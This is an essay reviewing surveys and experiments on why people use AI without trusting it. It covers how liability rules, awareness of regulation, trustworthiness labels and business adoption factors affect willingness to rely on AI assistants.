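Surveys show that many people use AI without trusting it. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% of people intentionally used AI regularly and 54% were wary of trusting it, so at least a fifth were both regular users and wary.

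Newer American surveys show a wider gap between use and trust. HumanXAI's *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from spring 2026 in which 21% of Americans trusted AI most or almost all of the time, and 76% trusted it rarely or only sometimes. In the same poll, 27% had never used AI tools, down from 33% in an earlier poll. So about half of Americans have used AI but don't usually trust it. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports similar use in another survey, where nearly two-thirds used AI at least weekly.

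Distrust of AI has also lasted while use has grown. *Americans are using AI, but they still don't trust it* (Lee, 2025) describes 14 survey waves by the research company Conjointly, covering 7,011 Americans between June 2023 and December 2025. Adoption rose over that period, but fear of AI did not fall.

This makes sense if people risk almost nothing by trying an assistant. Someone who asks for a recipe or a summary loses a few minutes if the answer is bad. Trusting an assistant with money, health information or a decision is a bigger step, and people may take it much later or not at all.

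Consumers seem most afraid of AI when money is involved. Vaughn reports that 55% of consumers refuse to let AI complete a purchase. According to Forkast's *The 9th Circuit's browser analogy leaves a liability vacuum*, a June 2026 survey found that only 14% trusted AI to buy something without checking first. Both figures come from the trade press and are self-reported. Even willing customers may struggle to buy through an assistant. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming* (2026) attributes this to security protocols, missing technical standards and retailers' policies, and a panellist in the article named liability as one of many unsolved problems.

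People seem less cautious about data. Almost half of the employees Gillespie and colleagues surveyed about using AI at work admitted to using it against company policy, including by uploading sensitive company information to public tools. But that information belonged to their employers, and they may guard their own medical records more carefully.

Two-thirds of these employees said they had relied on AI's output for decisions without evaluating it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites company surveys in which 62% to 74% of younger Americans used generative AI to manage their finances. Such surveys rarely distinguish between using AI to draw up a budget and letting it choose a pension. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) similarly argues that most studies measure intentions or self-reported use and don't observe people relying on AI for important decisions.

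Gillespie and colleagues take a more favourable view of regulation, concluding that an effective regulatory framework is important for adoption. People who thought that current laws made AI safe enough were much more likely to trust it (a correlation of 0.67) and somewhat more likely to use it (0.45). In their statistical model, confidence in laws and institutions was the strongest driver of trust, much stronger than concern about risks.

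The correlation has other possible explanations. Income, or the training and jobs that come with it, could raise both confidence in regulation and use of AI. Among people with high incomes, 69% thought existing regulation was sufficient and over 80% used AI regularly, compared with 28% and under half of people with low incomes. People who already use AI without trouble may also conclude that the law is good enough.

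Changes over time fit the trust argument poorly. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the average rating of whether laws were adequate stayed at 4.0. A growing belief that the law protected employees therefore didn't cause the rise, though better laws might still have raised use further.

### What experiments have found

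The most encouraging evidence comes from surveys. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 70% of more than 2,300 Australians surveyed said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. But people who support regulation have a reason to say yes, and saying yes doesn't commit them to using AI more.

Erlei's experiment used real money to study credence goods, services whose quality the customer can't judge, such as a diagnosis or a car repair. Each consumer had either a big or a small problem, with equal odds, and earned 10 points if an expert solved it. Only the expert knew which it was. A cheap treatment fixed small problems, and an expensive one fixed both. Consumers could also stay out of the market and collect 1.6 points. Some consumers faced human experts, and others faced an AI expert, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Erlei had instructed to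 earn as much as possible for another player.

| Rule | Consumers who approached an AI expert | Consumers who approached a human expert |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 44% to 50% | 66% |
| Liability: the expert must solve the problem | 77% to 78% | 78% |

The AI results are ranges because Erlei tested three versions, each with about 200 consumers. Liability raised participation by about 30 percentage points for AI experts and 12 for human experts, closing the gap between them. This is the strongest evidence that a rule about responsibility can make people more willing to rely on AI.

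Part of the effect came from consumers getting a better deal. In one version without liability, the AI charged 5 points and always chose the cheap treatment. A consumer who approached it gained 5 points half the time and lost 5 the other half, averaging zero, so staying out was the better choice. With liability, the AI raised its price to 8 points, but the consumer was sure to gain 2. Consumers earned more in total, but nearly two-thirds of the extra value went to the AI's owners. In another version, the AI charged less with liability than without it, and consumers got most of the gain.

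The experiment also met most of the five conditions by design. The loss was in money, nobody disputed it, and consumers had to pass a test on the rules before taking part. Liability also forced the AI to solve the problem, whereas real companies can at most promise compensation for a wrong answer.

Outside the laboratory, the effect of a rule depends most on whether people know it exists. Gillespie and colleagues found that 83% of people knew of no law or policy on AI in their country. If the other 17% responded as strongly as Erlei's consumers, and nobody else changed their behaviour, participation would rise by about 5 percentage points instead of 30. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports a similar lack of awareness, based on a poll of 1,001 people for an association of German certification companies.

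People may trust regulators without knowing the rules, but the evidence varies with the question asked. Pew Research Center (2025) found that about seven in ten Germans had at least some trust in the EU to regulate AI effectively. In the German poll, 68% had little or no confidence that government policies in Germany and Europe would limit AI's risks.

Certification labels could help by making the protection visible to customers, as the Chinese meal app did with its insurance. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) tested a "trustworthy AI" label on fictional systems in three experiments and measured, on a seven-point scale, how strongly people intended to use them.

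| Experiment | People | Effect of the label on intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| First | 128, recruited through social media and messages | +1.1 points |
| Second | 232, recruited in the same way | +2.2 for a simple label, +2.5 for one listing the principles |
| Third | 846, selected to represent the UK population | +0.55 |

The label's effect was smallest in the largest and most representative sample. Even there, the comparison group read that the system had "not received a certification label", so some of the difference may come from people reacting badly to the lack of a label. People who saw a labelled system also had less confidence in the competence of unlabelled ones. A label might therefore move users from one company to another without increasing the total number of users.

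The third experiment compared systems that recommend music with systems that screen job or university applications. If the label worked by reducing fear of a serious loss, it should have had a larger effect for application screening, but the effect was about the same for both. Job applicants usually don't choose whether an employer screens them with AI, so their "intention to use" such a system may reflect approval more than adoption.

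Accurate labels can also lower trust. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people a hypothetical smart fridge and voice assistant labelled as having low, intermediate or high data protection. Trust rose with each level, and people were willing to pay more for better protection. They trusted unlabelled products about as much as those with an intermediate rating. Labelling every product would therefore reduce trust in the worst ones, which is good for consumers but wouldn't necessarily increase adoption.

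A general claim of trustworthiness may do little to change how people judge an AI system. Dorsch and Deroy, in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Using the word "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" didn't significantly change their judgements of specific situations.

None of these experiments tested whether a law leads people to start using a real assistant. Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026) designed a closer test with participants in the United States and Europe, but it used a hypothetical app that reads a person's email to help them write. The test randomly varied the regulatory regime, the privacy warnings and whether the app was on by default. No published experiment appears to have tested whether insurance makes people more willing to use an AI assistant.

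### Business users

Businesses have also adopted AI quickly, although the American caps on payment losses don't cover businesses. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% in 2022 to 71% in 2024.

Distrust is a minor reason employees don't use AI at work. About 27% of employees never used it at work, and 58% of these said it wasn't helpful or needed for their job. Only 12% of non-users, or about 3% of all employees, said they didn't trust it. In several rich countries, including the United States and Australia, 15% to 20% of non-users mentioned distrust.

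Among large firms, cost and reorganisation seem to matter more. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that adoption more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, with technology companies well ahead. It attributes much of the delay elsewhere to the cost of running capable models and the need to retrain staff and change how they work, which can lower productivity before raising it.

*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) studied which public companies bought OpenAI's business product. Companies that had invested more per employee in management and administration, research or software were more likely to buy it in a given year. Doubling the investment in management and administration went with an increase of at most 1.4 percentage points in that likelihood. Without technology and research-heavy companies, the link was half as strong and no longer statistically significant. The study uses data on actual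 purchases rather than survey answers, but it didn't measure companies' legal worries, so it can't rule out that liability also held some back.

Laws may affect how much businesses use AI by influencing what employers allow. Among employees who never used AI at work, 14% said their employer didn't approve or allow the tools, slightly more than the share who mentioned distrust. Some employers may have banned AI because they didn't know who would be liable for its mistakes, though employers weren't surveyed about their reasons. If so, clear rules could help them as electronic-signature laws helped lenders.

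Hospitals are a likely place for such an effect. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* surveyed 109 doctors, managers and other staff at one Romanian centre in 2026. Only 24.8% were familiar with the AI Act, compared with 67.9% for the GDPR. Staff who better understood liability for AI errors were more confident about disclosing those errors, and more confident staff were readier to adopt AI. The sample is small, and some staff may have learned about AI's legal risks because they were already enthusiastic about the technology.

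Liability can also push professionals towards AI. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation than for following it. A doctor who knows this has a reason to follow the AI even without trusting it.
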